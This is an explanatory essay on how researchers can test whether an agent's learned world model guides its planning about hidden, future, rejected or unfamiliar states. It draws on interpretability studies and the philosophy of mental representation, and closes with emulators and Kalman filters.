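# How to Tell Whether a Learned World Model Guides an Agent's Planning About States It Never Observes

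## What a world model is and which states an agent never observes

A world model is an internal structure, in an animal or a machine, that encodes states of the environment and, in a stronger sense of the term, how actions change them. Engineers build world models into some artificial agents on purpose. Other agents learn to act without any such component, yet researchers still find signals inside them that match the world. It is hard to tell from outside whether those signals play any part in choosing actions. For example, a delivery robot might turn left at a junction when a crate blocks the right-hand corridor, out of its camera's view. The robot may have seen someone wheel the crate that way an hour earlier and predicted that the crate would block its path. Or it may have learned over many runs that turning left works better when the light is dim, and the light is dim because the crate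 covers a lamp. The robot turns left in either case. If the lamp had burnt out and nobody had moved a crate, a robot with the dim-light habit would still turn left, but a robot that predicted where crates were would have no reason to avoid the right-hand corridor.

### States, policies and plans

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets it out for agents in general. The state, s, is the set of facts about the environment that determine what follows from each action, here the positions of the robot and the crate and which doors are open. The observation is the input the agent receives, here a camera image, which may cover only part of the state. When the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A transition model is an internal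 estimate of that probability. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state.

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns its input and memory into an action. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), where h is the history of observations and actions so far and g is the task. The expression doesn't include a next state, so an agent can in principle act well using a rule that goes directly from history to action. Planning means choosing an action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. A robot that plans uses its transition model to predict that "right, then forward" would leave it facing a crate, gives that state a low value, and then evaluates "left, then forward" in the same way. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) use the word more broadly in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, where planning is any extra computation that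 improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data, including the rehearsal of old experience. Only the narrower sense distinguishes the two explanations of the left turn.

"World model" is an even looser term. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, find no consensus on its definition and distinguish models meant for understanding the present situation from models meant for predicting what comes next. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, limit their definition to the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) centers its definition on those effects, so that a world model predicts the next state from a given state and action. A network can therefore have a world model under one definition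 but not another, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model by the access it gives. An agent with a model can query any state and action, in any order, and then return to where it started, while an agent without one must act and continue from wherever the action leaves it. Designers supply or train the model in a model-based agent such as MuZero, a game-playing system that uses a learned model to search through possible moves. Model-free agents learn a policy, or estimates of how much reward to expect, directly from experience.

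The designers of a model-based agent know where its model is. Model-free agents that behave as though they plan are harder cases. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Networks of this type have no explicit model, yet they outperform MuZero at the game and do better with extra computing time before acting. These results could come from planning or from what Bush and colleagues call complex learned heuristics.

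Researchers test whether such a network encodes a feature of the world by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the network's activations (the numbers its units take on as it runs). If a probe detects "crate round the corner" from the robot's activations much more accurately than the same kind of classifier does from the raw camera image, the network has put that information into a form a simple classifier can use. This doesn't show whether any other part of the network uses it.

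An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single unit that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that unit at zero made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at one made it produce positive text.

### Four kinds of unobserved state

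The crate is hidden now, meaning it exists when the agent chooses but is missing from the current observation. In the textbook method Zhu describes for such cases, the agent maintains a belief, a probability distribution over states given the history. It updates its old belief with the transition model, then corrects the result against the new observation using Bayes' rule. If the crate stays put, the transition step changes nothing, so the agent needs only memory to track it. A robot could therefore represent the crate accurately without being able to predict what pushing it would do.

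Other unobserved states lie in the future, such as the square where a Sokoban box will be ten moves from now. The Sokoban player sees the whole board, so predicting the box's position gives no evidence that the agent can represent hidden facts about the present. Much of the future also depends on the agent's own moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They took the labels from the agent's actual moves in the rest of the episode. A network that chose its moves without using a world model might still encode both features, simply because it had already chosen those moves.

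An agent also never observes the states it considers and rejects. In one Sokoban level that Bush and colleagues show, the probe's output first traces an obvious route for a box and then, as the network continues computing, replaces it with a longer route that works. Because the box never travels the obvious route, no later event confirms or refutes what the network encoded about it, and that encoding cannot be explained as a mere correlation with what happens. Evidence about futures that come true therefore cannot show whether an agent represents the ones it rejects. Planning in the narrow sense depends on representing them, since an agent that compares consequences needs some estimate of the consequences of actions it does not take.

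Finally, a state may be one the agent never met in training. Bush and colleagues, for example, tried their player on levels with additional boxes and targets. Such a state may be in full view and count as unobserved only because it was absent from training, but the kinds overlap, so it may also be hidden or in the future. Competence on familiar states is a poor guide to competence on unfamiliar ones. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained a language model to write out plans for classical planning problems such as stacking blocks. It became nearly perfect on problems like those in its training set. Probes could recover from its activations whether an action was valid, but only some of the facts about the state. Training data that covered more of the possible states, such as random sequences of valid moves, generally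 improved recovery on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. What a network encodes about familiar states may therefore depend a good deal on which states its training covered.

### What else could explain the left turn

Suppose a probe finds a signal inside the robot that represents a crate, and the robot turns left. The robot may not have used that signal to choose the turn. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two parts, one of which contains a world model while the later layers take their input only from the other. They add that this could easily happen in practice, because with enough units to combine, some linear probe will pick out a simple aspect of the world that the network never uses. The natural check is to intervene on the signal. If changing it never changes the turn, there is little reason to think that the signal guides the turn.

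An intervention does not by itself rule out a learned reflex, a direct link from a stimulus to a response. If the robot's dim-light signal is changed, the robot may well turn right even though that signal never stood for a crate. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recount how early twentieth-century psychologists pictured an animal as a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensations to outgoing movements. Reflexes need not be crude. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. It would score perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game.

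A cached value, which is a stored estimate of how good an action is without a record of why, is harder to tell from foresight. In dim light, the robot might store 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right, and choose the larger. It is then comparing options by their expected future reward. But Dolan and Dayan explain that this kind of control replaces the simulation of future states with memory, and that its values are "divorced from the outcomes that they predict". If the destination at the end of the left-hand corridor loses its worth, the 0.8 stays the same until the robot goes there and gets less reward than predicted. *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine and energy expenditure, describes such values as inscrutable because one can't examine how the agent arrived at them.

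The boundary between a value function and a world model is not always clear. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports on a model-free agent in Crafter, a survival game. The researchers changed one thing at a time in a game state and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. The estimate reflected the rule for when the player can collect a diamond and the effect of food and water on health, and they concluded that the value function forms a world model. Their evidence shows that a cached value can closely reflect an environment's rules. However, a value function returns expected reward, and an estimate that moves in the right direction does not establish that the agent can predict the next state.

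The remaining rival is a stored copy of past experience. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a memory of transitions they have been through, each with its state, action, reward and next state. The simplest kind of learned transition model is hardly different. It estimates the probability of s′ after action a in state s by counting:

T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / Σ n(s, a, s″), with the sum running over all next states s″,

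where n is the number of times the agent saw that transition. Moerland and colleagues accordingly treat a replay buffer as a version of the same table that keeps the raw data. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that at state-action pairs the agent has already seen, replay may be indistinguishable from an accurate deterministic model. It can also serve an agent very well: on Atari video games their replay-based agent outscored a model-based one with less experience and less computation. The difference shows at states that are missing from the memory. An ordinary replay buffer has no entry to return there, whereas a learned model can still produce a prediction, right or wrong, and an agent can plan from it. If every test of the robot uses corridors and obstacles from its training, recall of an earlier run explains a correct turn as well as prediction does.

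### Containing information, containing a model, using it

Saying that a network "has a world model" can mean that its activations contain information about the state, that it contains a transition model, or that it uses a transition model to choose actions. A network must have a transition model to use one, and the model is of little help without information about the state to apply it to. But a network can contain information about the state without having a transition model, and it can have a transition model without using it to choose actions.

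Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, show that language models can fail to act on information they represent internally. They had three models navigate a 5 × 5 grid, seeing only the four adjacent cells at each step. A linear probe very accurately recovered the part of the map seen so far. Another probe ranked the available moves by the remaining distance to the goal. At between 34.2 and 58.3 per cent of the decision points, depending on the model, this second probe identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one. The opposite mismatch occurred at no more than 1.8 per cent. The weakest model reached the goal on about 13 per cent of maps and fell into back-and-forth loops on 81 per cent.

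Some of the ranking skill may come from the probe, which was trained on labeled examples. Still, the probe gave the correct order where a known obstacle forced a detour and a simple distance rule failed. Adjusting the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on which move the models chose. An adjustment learned from how activations shift when a cell changes from free to blocked affected the choice more consistently. So the models held information that could affect their choices but often did not.

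*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment's transitions. One can estimate the transition probabilities by giving the agent many goals and seeing which actions it chooses. This proof assumes that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and tightens the error bound on the estimate from order 1/√n to order (log n)/n, where n measures how much planning the goals require.

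In these proofs, the investigator rather than the agent computes the environment's dynamics from the policy. A policy may hold enough information for this and still consist internally of an enormous collection of reflexes, one for each goal and situation. The theorems constrain what a capable policy must encode, but not how the agent arrives at an action.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They do not require a separate component labelled as a model, so a model-free network can qualify. To show that the robot at the junction plans in this sense, one would have to find an internal state that encodes the crate as the outcome of turning right, and show that the network derives this state from that possible action. One would also have to show that changing the predicted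 outcome, while keeping the camera image and the dim light the same, makes the robot turn right.

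## When an internal signal counts as a representation

In a robot with the dim-light habit, an internal signal varies with the crate and controls the left turn, yet it would be odd to say that the signal stands for a crate. The philosopher William Ramsey named this general problem the job description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Anyone who calls an internal state a representation must show what the state does in the system that makes it a stand-in for something, rather than just a reliable link in a causal chain.

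*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) explains that Ramsey separates this challenge from the question of content, which is what a state represents, given that it represents something. A researcher who reports that a unit represents crates has answered the question of content but may not have asked whether the unit represents anything at all. *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (Gładziejewski, 2015) compares the word "representation" with the word "pump". To call the heart a pump is to say what it does in blood circulation, and calling part of a brain or a network a representation should be just as informative.

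Ward draws two constraints from Ramsey's book. First, what scientists call a representation should have something in common with what people ordinarily call representations, such as maps, books and compass needles. Second, the criteria for counting as a representation must not be so strict that they exclude useful cases or so loose that nearly everything meets them. Ramsey worried mostly about criteria that were too loose.

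### Detectors and the functions they acquire

Ramsey argues mainly against treating detectors, or "receptors", as representations. A detector is a state that some condition in the world regularly and reliably activates. *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi, 2018) lists some familiar examples, including cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the Venus flytrap's prey-detecting mechanism. Ramsey objects that reliable activation is far too common to make something a representation. If it were enough, a gun's firing pin would represent the position of the trigger, because the trigger reliably moves it. Smoke would represent fire, and the immune system would represent infections. Describing each part's effect on the next explains how the gun fires, and saying that one part represents another adds nothing. Ramsey concludes that detectors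 are "relay switches".

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, replies that this reasoning would also do away with most of science. Electrostatic forces operate everywhere and contribute to the copying of DNA into RNA, but nobody infers from this that the concepts of molecular biology explain nothing distinctive. Similarly, smoke and firing pins covary with their causes, but this does not show that a detector does nothing distinctive inside a system that learns and acts. Rupert emphasizes the larger system that contains the detector and the learning that gave the detector its place in that system.

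Rupert builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who defined information strictly. An internal state v carries the information that i when P(i | v) = 1, meaning i is certain whenever v is active. Suppose seeing a cow activates v in a farmhand, but seeing a horse in poor light sometimes does too. Then v carries only the information "cow or horse". Information in this sense can never be wrong, but Dretske held that a representation must be able to be wrong, so v does not yet represent anything.

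Signal v acquires the function of indicating cows through learning. When v is active, the farmhand sometimes fetches a milking stool. The stool is useful only if the animal is a cow, and when it is, the link between v and fetching the stool gets stronger. Eventually v controls the fetching because of its connection with cows. It then has the function of indicating cows, so its activation by a horse is an error.

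Dretske used the same story to explain how content can matter to behaviour. An opera singer's voice can break a glass whatever her words mean. Similarly, v moves the farmhand's legs through its physical properties alone. But v's connection with cows explains why v came to control this movement rather than another. Dretske called this a structuring cause, as opposed to the triggering cause that sets off a particular movement.

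Other philosophers explain the function differently. Ruth Millikan grounds it in evolutionary history, which doesn't help with artificial systems. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites Nicholas Shea's view that functions can also come from learning or design, as long as the internal states play reliable roles in guiding successful behaviour. A trained network could have functions of this kind. Rupert's examples of such learning processes include backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors.

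According to *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey aims his counterexamples at Dretske's version as well. A history of learning may explain how a relay came to be where it is, but Ramsey thinks it does not turn the relay into a representation.

The dim-light robot learned to turn left in dim light because those turns kept it clear of crates. By Dretske's reasoning, its dim-light signal may have acquired the function of indicating a blocked corridor. If so, the signal misrepresents a clear corridor as blocked when the lamp burns out. Even then, the robot may not be planning, because the signal is connected to a left turn and nothing in the robot predicts what would happen if it turned right. So even if Dretske is right about representation, finding that a signal has a learned function is not enough to tell whether an agent is planning or acting out of habit.

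### Carrying information, being usable, being used

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties an internal state may have. When a rat looks for food in a maze, one of its internal states carries information about a feature of the maze if the state depends statistically on that feature. The information is useful if it bears on the rat's goals. Information about the texture of the walls normally doesn't help the rat find its way, but it is useful if the rat could climb out. The information is in a usable format if some other part of the system could extract it. The state is used if it has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour.

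A signal can have some of these properties without the others. Signals from the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder can't extract it until the brain has processed the signals further. Wall texture may be easy to decode but irrelevant to the task. A state may also carry useful information in a format that is easy to decode, yet have no effect on anything.

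Baker and colleagues sort the ways researchers talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the system must also be able to use the state, so the information must be relevant to its goals or in a usable format. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state.

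Ramsey would presumably say that only Level 3 comes close to meeting the job description. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, writing that later ones are not necessarily more correct, that one level need not contain another, and that each suits different research. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers placed their own thinking about representation at a higher level than their published claims, and none placed it lower.

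Level 1 is a poor fit for imagined scenes. It requires a representation to depend on something, usually taken to be a state of the world that reaches the senses. It is unclear what sensory data the internal state would depend on when the scene is imagined, or how. The problem is smaller for a crate that is currently hidden, because the robot's activations can depend on an earlier observation of it. It is greatest for a future the robot rejects, because that future never happens.

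Level 1 also cannot account for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual system still carries as much information about the object's position as before, so measuring that information does not reveal the error.

Level 2 can accommodate imagination because its criterion is what a state could be useful for. Baker and colleagues give the example of place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Some researchers interpret their activity as representing imagined maze routes that a mouse has never taken. Such activity carries little information about where the mouse is now, but it could help with a later task.

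The linear probe is a typical Level 2 tool. Training one requires assumptions about which information matters and which formats the rest of the network can read. The grid-navigating language models that Luo and colleagues tested held information that met the Level 2 standard, but they often failed to act on it.

Evidence for Level 3 usually comes from interventions. In well-known experiments, monkeys judged which way most of the dots in a moving field were going. Interfering with a particular area of the visual cortex changed their judgments, which is much of the evidence that this area represents the direction of motion. But a state's effect on behaviour does not establish what the state represents. For example, a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the frog's strike at its prey, yet biologists still disagree over whether it represents food or just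 small moving objects.

Not every effect on behaviour comes from content. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke might also change how the frog strikes, and nobody would count the damage as a representation of a worm. An experimenter therefore has to show that behaviour changes as it should if the signal has the proposed content. Making the robot turn right by disturbing its activations is weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if changing the crate's encoded position from the right-hand corridor to the left-hand one made the robot turn right and also altered other choices that depend on where the crate is.

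Level 3 can also miss states whose effects come later. A person who memorises a foreign phrase by its sound can't use it until they have learned some of the language. A prediction that the robot makes and then discards might also seem unused, because no movement follows from it. Baker and colleagues allow for cases like this by counting an effect on another part of the system as use. If predicting a crate on the right lowers the value the robot gives to turning right, the prediction counts as used even though the robot never goes there.

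### A car with a map for a steering mechanism

Ramsey rejects only some kinds of internal representation. In *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau (2011) reports that Ramsey accepts the structured kind assumed by the computational theory of mind. Gładziejewski starts from structured representations and gives four conditions for a mechanism to count as representational: structural resemblance, action guidance, decoupling and error detection.

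He offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient, but says explicitly that they are not a definition. Like Ramsey, he thinks the concept of representation is probably organised around typical examples. A mechanism that meets all four conditions works enough like a map to count as a representation. One that fails a condition might still represent in some other way, so a single failure can't prove that a network has no representations.

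His running example is a self-driving car that Ramsey took from the philosopher Robert Cummins. The car has to get through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls. Inside the car, a rudder moves along a groove shaped like the track as the car moves forward. The rudder turns the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels, so the car turns left when the groove bends left. If the groove has the right shape, the car gets through even though nothing in its steering mechanism responds to the walls.

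The groove resembles the track in structure. Gładziejewski takes his account of this from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Let V be a set of objects in the vehicle, the thing that does the representing, and let R_V be a set of relations among them. Let O and R_O be the corresponding sets for the thing represented. The two systems are

S_V = (V, R_V) and S_O = (O, R_O).

They resemble each other in structure if, for at least some of the objects in V and some of the relations in R_V, there are one-to-one mappings f from V to O and g from R_V to R_O such that

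if r(v₁, v₂) holds, then g(r)(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds,

where r is a relation in R_V, written here for two objects v₁ and v₂. In words, whenever a relation holds between parts of the vehicle, the matching relation holds between the matching parts of the world. In the car, V contains points along the groove and O contains points along the track. If one centimetre of groove corresponds to ten metres of track, then a left-hand bend three centimetres along the groove corresponds to a left-hand bend thirty metres along the track.

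The match can be partial, since the definition requires only some objects and some relations to correspond. The corresponding relations can also be of different kinds. On a weather map, for example, the spacing between lines corresponds to how steeply air pressure changes. Similarly, distances between patterns of activation in a network could correspond to distances on a grid, even if nothing in the network is shaped like a grid.

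A winding river or a dropped piece of string might resemble the track as closely as the groove does. Gładziejewski therefore requires that the mechanism's success depend on the resemblance, and that this dependence come from how the mechanism works rather than from accident. To check this, one can alter the groove and see whether the car crashes on the old track but gets through a track changed to match. The same reasoning suggests a demanding test for a network. Editing its encoded map should make it fail in its present environment, and changing the environment to fit the edited map should make it succeed again.

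Action guidance means that the system uses the resemblance to control what it does. The groove guides the car through a consumer, Millikan's term for the part of a system that uses the representational vehicle, here the groove, to do its own job. The consumer is the steering wheel, and its job is to turn the front wheels in a way that suits the track, so its success depends on facts outside the mechanism. The steering wheel has causal contact only with the groove, through the rudder, and not with the track, so it does its job properly only if the groove matches the track. It doesn't have to interpret or understand anything, so the account doesn't require a little person inside the machine who reads the map.

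The consumer of a signal is the part of the network that uses it to guide behavior. This part is not obvious, so researchers have to find it. A probe can't be the consumer, because it is the experimenter's tool. In the robot, the consumer would be whatever computation takes in the encoded position of the crate and produces the turn.

Resemblance and usefulness are not enough to make a signal a representation. Gładziejewski credits Tonneau with the example of a key. A key opens a door only if its shape corresponds to the lock's, and the person who turns it depends on that correspondence, yet nobody would say that the key represents the lock. A map is different because its owner can plan a route at home and discover on the journey that the map is wrong. Gładziejewski therefore adds two conditions. A representation must be able to guide action without contact with what it represents, which he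 calls decoupling, and its user must be able to detect its errors.

### Errors the system can detect

The error condition comes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard. An observer can see that a groove has the wrong shape by comparing it with the track, but the system cannot compare its internal state with the world from the outside. Bickhard argues that it can instead detect when its actions fail. If an action succeeds only when the world is a certain way, its failure indicates that the world is not that way.

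Gładziejewski uses this idea to explain what an error is. Suppose the car enters an S-shaped track, but its groove has a different shape. The groove represents the track it would have guided the car through safely. An error is a mismatch between that track and the one the car is actually on.

He describes two ways a mechanism could detect a mistake. Both can be illustrated with a more elaborate car that can select among several grooves. In the first, sensors on the car's sides register each time it bounces off a wall, and after a certain number of bounces it stops and selects another groove. In the second, the car predicts what its distance sensors will read at each point if the groove is right, and it stops if the actual readings differ too much from the prediction. This comparison can reveal a mistake before the car hits anything and show where on the track the mistake lies.

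Only the second method, comparing predictions with observations, resembles what a transition model makes possible. The difference matters for options the agent rejects. Suppose the robot wrongly predicts a crate in the right-hand corridor, so it goes left and arrives safely. The first method finds no error because no action has failed, and the robot may go on avoiding a clear corridor indefinitely. With the second method, the robot could correct itself if it later glimpsed the empty corridor. If it never does, neither method helps. Gładziejewski requires that an agent have the resources to detect errors, and an agent can have them and still miss some errors.

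Error detection doesn't distinguish a world model from a cached value, because an agent also corrects its cached values when a reward is smaller than predicted. In that case the prediction is about reward, not about a state of the world such as the position of a crate. Researchers who find an error signal in a network therefore need to establish what the prediction is about and whether the signal can change what the network does next, which is especially difficult when the network's weights no longer change.

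Gładziejewski concedes that his four conditions are restrictive, but he thinks they have to be to meet Ramsey's challenge. He thinks at least two existing theories satisfy them. One is Rick Grush's theory that the brain contains emulators, which are internal models of the body and its surroundings. Emulators predict the sensory results of a movement, and the brain corrects them against the actual results. The other is predictive coding, the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world when the predictions fail. He does not claim to have shown that either theory is true.

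### States that direct action

The robot may or may not carry out a plan such as "left, then forward", but unlike a map, the plan is neither true nor false of the building. Ward calls a state descriptive if it carries information about the world and directive if it shapes what the system does. Blueprints and the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner are everyday examples of directive representations. Most answers to Ramsey's challenge explain how a state can track or simulate something in the world, and Ward argues that these answers don't clearly apply to directive states.

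Ward calls a state that reliably causes a specific behaviour a trigger. It is the directive counterpart of a detector. For example, a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires, but it would be strange to say that the neuron represents the command to contract.

Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. A state in the premotor cortex, for example, can lead an animal to grasp an object with different fingers and from different starting positions. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Calling such states representations helps to explain how the outcome stays the same while the movements needed to reach it vary. Even a state that has always produced the same grip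 would qualify if it would produce a different one after the animal lost a finger.

"Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. This excludes the states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced. They contribute to throwing a ball, but also to many other actions, and they don't represent the throw.

Ward considers the objection that almost any trigger can meet the criterion if one divides behaviours finely enough. For example, someone might count circulating blood at 80 heartbeats a minute and at 90 as two behaviours. One possible reply is that the purpose of the explanation settles which differences matter, but Ward acknowledges that this makes being a representation relative to what one wants to explain. Another is that two behaviours are distinct only if the consumer of the state treats them differently, but Ward acknowledges that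 this may turn out to be circular. Anyone who applies the criterion to a network therefore has to say in advance which behaviours count as different.

Ward's criterion can naturally be applied to the Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues studied. If the state detected by their probe for the next push only ever produces that one push, it is a trigger. A state would meet the criterion if it got a box to a particular target, and did so by another route when something blocked the first. Changing that state slightly should change which target the box reaches.

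Even then, the agent might not be planning. A robot could contain a state that directs it to the loading bay and steer around each obstacle only after bumping into it. It would reach the same outcome through different movements, as Ward requires, without predicting the result of any of them. To plan, it would also need descriptive states that encode where each route would lead. Ward allows that a single state can be both descriptive and directive, which Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation. An internal state that encodes a Sokoban agent's next push might therefore be an instruction to push the box, a prediction of where the box will go, or both. Correctly decoding the direction of the push with a probe doesn't show which of these it is.

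## Using a representation when the thing it represents is absent

Decoupling is the ability to guide action without contact with what is represented. The robot at the junction needs this ability because the crate is out of its camera's view and the collision it should avoid will never happen if it chooses well. A signal that works only while its object acts on the robot would not help with either.

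### Problems that seem to need a stand-in

Gładziejewski cites the philosopher John Haugeland for the idea that a system can use a representation even when its object is not "reliably present and manifest". A plant that bends toward the light doesn't need a representation of the light, because the light itself causes the stem to bend. The plant would need a representation to bend toward where the light will be tomorrow morning.

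Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, built an argument on this idea. They were replying to researchers in robotics and dynamical systems who doubted that brains need internal representations. One of these, the philosopher Tim van Gelder, used the example of the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Spinning weights rise as the engine speeds up and partly close a valve, which slows the engine and lowers the weights again. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, compares such loops to ballroom dancing, where each partner's movements continuously shape the other's. Van Gelder thought "x represents y" was too one-way a description of these loops. He preferred coupled differential equations, in which the current value of each quantity, inner or outer, helps determine how the other changes.

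Clark and Toribio replied that these examples leave out what they called "representation-hungry" problems. These problems concern things that are absent, non-existent or highly abstract, so information from the current surroundings doesn't seem to be enough to guide behaviour. Clark's examples include planning next year's holiday and counting the windows of one's old house from memory.

Clark also distinguishes between weak and strong internal stand-ins. A weak stand-in carries information about something and helps to control behaviour. For instance, some neurons in a rat's brain encode which way its head is facing, and the rat uses this information to run mazes. These neurons count as a weak stand-in even if they work only while the head is facing that way. A strong stand-in can systematically produce appropriate behaviour even when the thing it stands for is absent or doesn't exist. Clark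 regards strong stand-ins as the clearest cases of internal representation, and he points out that van Gelder's examples never test for them, because the governor is always attached to its engine.

Scientists also use strong stand-ins outside their heads. *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* (Pesonen, 2026) describes surrogate reasoning, in which a researcher studies a model because the real system is too large, distant or complex to study directly. Researchers can use the same method to study systems that may not exist. A robot that considers turning right and then turns left would be doing something similar, since it would be reasoning about a turn it never makes.

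A critic could answer that thinking about absent things is rare, and that most intelligent behaviour is coping with what is present. Clark agrees that real-time responses come first in evolution and in individual development. But he thinks one mechanism may support both these responses and thinking about absent things, and his evidence comes from how people reach for things.

### The emulator

When someone reaches for a cup, signals from the arm take at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to affect the movement. Yet people seem to make corrections based on such signals within the first 70 milliseconds. Chemical plants have a similar problem, since operators who wait for signs that a reaction needs another ingredient may add it too late. Engineers solve this with an emulator, also called a forward model, which predicts feedback from the system's previous state and the command just issued. The controller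 can then act on the prediction before the real feedback arrives.

Clark and Rick Grush used the emulator as their minimal example of internal representation in *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999). They suggested that the brain circuit that speeds up reaching can also run disconnected from the arm to produce mental imagery. Grush developed this suggestion into a general account of movement, imagery and perception in *The emulation theory of representation* (2004).

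Grush explains the emulator with the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing state from imperfect measurements. He compares the filter to a ship's navigation team. The team starts from its last estimate of the ship's position and uses the engine speed and rudder angle to predict the current position. It then takes bearings on landmarks or stars and adjusts the estimate. The team should rely more on its prediction when the bearings are rough and the sea is calm, and more on the bearings when they are good but the currents are strong and unpredictable.

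For a robot moving along a straight corridor, the two steps can be as simple as this:

predicted position = last estimate + command

new estimate = predicted position + gain × (reading − predicted position)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The gain is the fraction of that error, between 0 and 1, that the filter corrects. In this one-dimensional case the best gain is P / (P + R), where P is the expected squared error of the prediction and R is the expected squared error of the reading. When the prediction and the reading are equally reliable, the gain is 0.5.

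Suppose the robot's last estimate is 2.0 metres and its command is +1, so the predicted position is 3.0. The sensor then reads 3.4, which makes the prediction error 0.4. With a gain of 0.5, the filter adds half of that error to the prediction, and the new estimate is 3.2. With a gain of 1, the estimate would be 3.4, the same as the reading, and the prediction would make no difference. Grush notes that the system would then amount to ordinary feedback control.

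If the readings stop, the effect is the same as setting the gain to 0. The robot starts again from 2.0 and issues the command +1. Its estimate becomes 3.0 and stays there, because nothing corrects it. After another +1, the estimate is 4.0. In Grush's general version, the state can have many variables, and the prediction step also includes changes the system undergoes by itself, such as a ship's continued drift after its engine stops.

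The figure of 4.0 is an estimate of where the robot is now if it has driven forward in the dark, or of where it would be after two moves if it has stayed still. Grush says that for imagery, the senses must have no effect on the emulator and the motor commands must not reach the body. The robot could then simulate +1 twice to get 4.0, return to its stored estimate of 2.0, and simulate −1 twice to get 0.0. It could compare the results and carry out only one of the sequences.

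Grush cites an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) as evidence that people use something like a Kalman filter during movement. Participants moved a hand without seeing it and then estimated its position. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the overestimate grew with the duration of the movement up to about one second, then shrank for longer movements. A Kalman filter would produce this pattern because errors in its predictions would build up until feedback from the arm arrived and corrected them. Wolpert and colleagues argued that neither feedback alone nor prediction alone could explain the results. However, the hand was moving throughout, so the experiment is evidence about how people estimate a current state they can't see, not how they imagine an alternative to it.

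Grush's evidence about imagined movement is weaker. People who have lost a limb may still feel that it is there, and some can move this phantom limb at will while others can't. Those who can't were often paralyzed in that limb for a time before the amputation. Grush suggests that the emulator learned during the paralysis that no command moves the limb, and that it never got this evidence when the amputation was immediate. He learned of the pattern through a personal communication and says it has exceptions, so it is suggestive at most.

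Grush uses phantom limbs to argue against the theory that imagery is just the brain's motor centres running while disconnected from the muscles. Patients with paralysed phantom limbs seem able to plan movements that they can't feel themselves make. A plan is therefore different from a prediction of how carrying it out would feel, and something has to convert the plan into the prediction. Grush compares the rival theory to a pilot who moves her hands and feet with no aircraft or flight simulator to respond. The same distinction applies to artificial agents. A network that internally runs through future moves but doesn't predict where they lead is rehearsing actions without evaluating their consequences.

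*Computational Thinkers*, a set of slides based on Clark and Grush's paper, describes a robot from Mel (1986) as an early artificial example. The robot moved around a simulated world of wire-frame shapes while a neural network learned to predict its next visual input from its current visual state and motor command. Later, the robot blocked its visual input and issued walking commands with its walking switched off. The network then produced a sequence of views, as if the robot were walking around the object.

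### Why persistence is not enough

A signal can outlast its object without being part of an emulator. Suppose a unit in a robot holds the last position reading, 2.0, and loses half its value at each step after the readings stop. It will be at 1.0 after one step and 0.5 after two, whether the robot imagines going forward or backward. The emulator's estimate, however, goes to 4.0 after two imagined steps forward and to 0.0 after two backward. A trace that didn't fade would stay at 2.0 in both cases.

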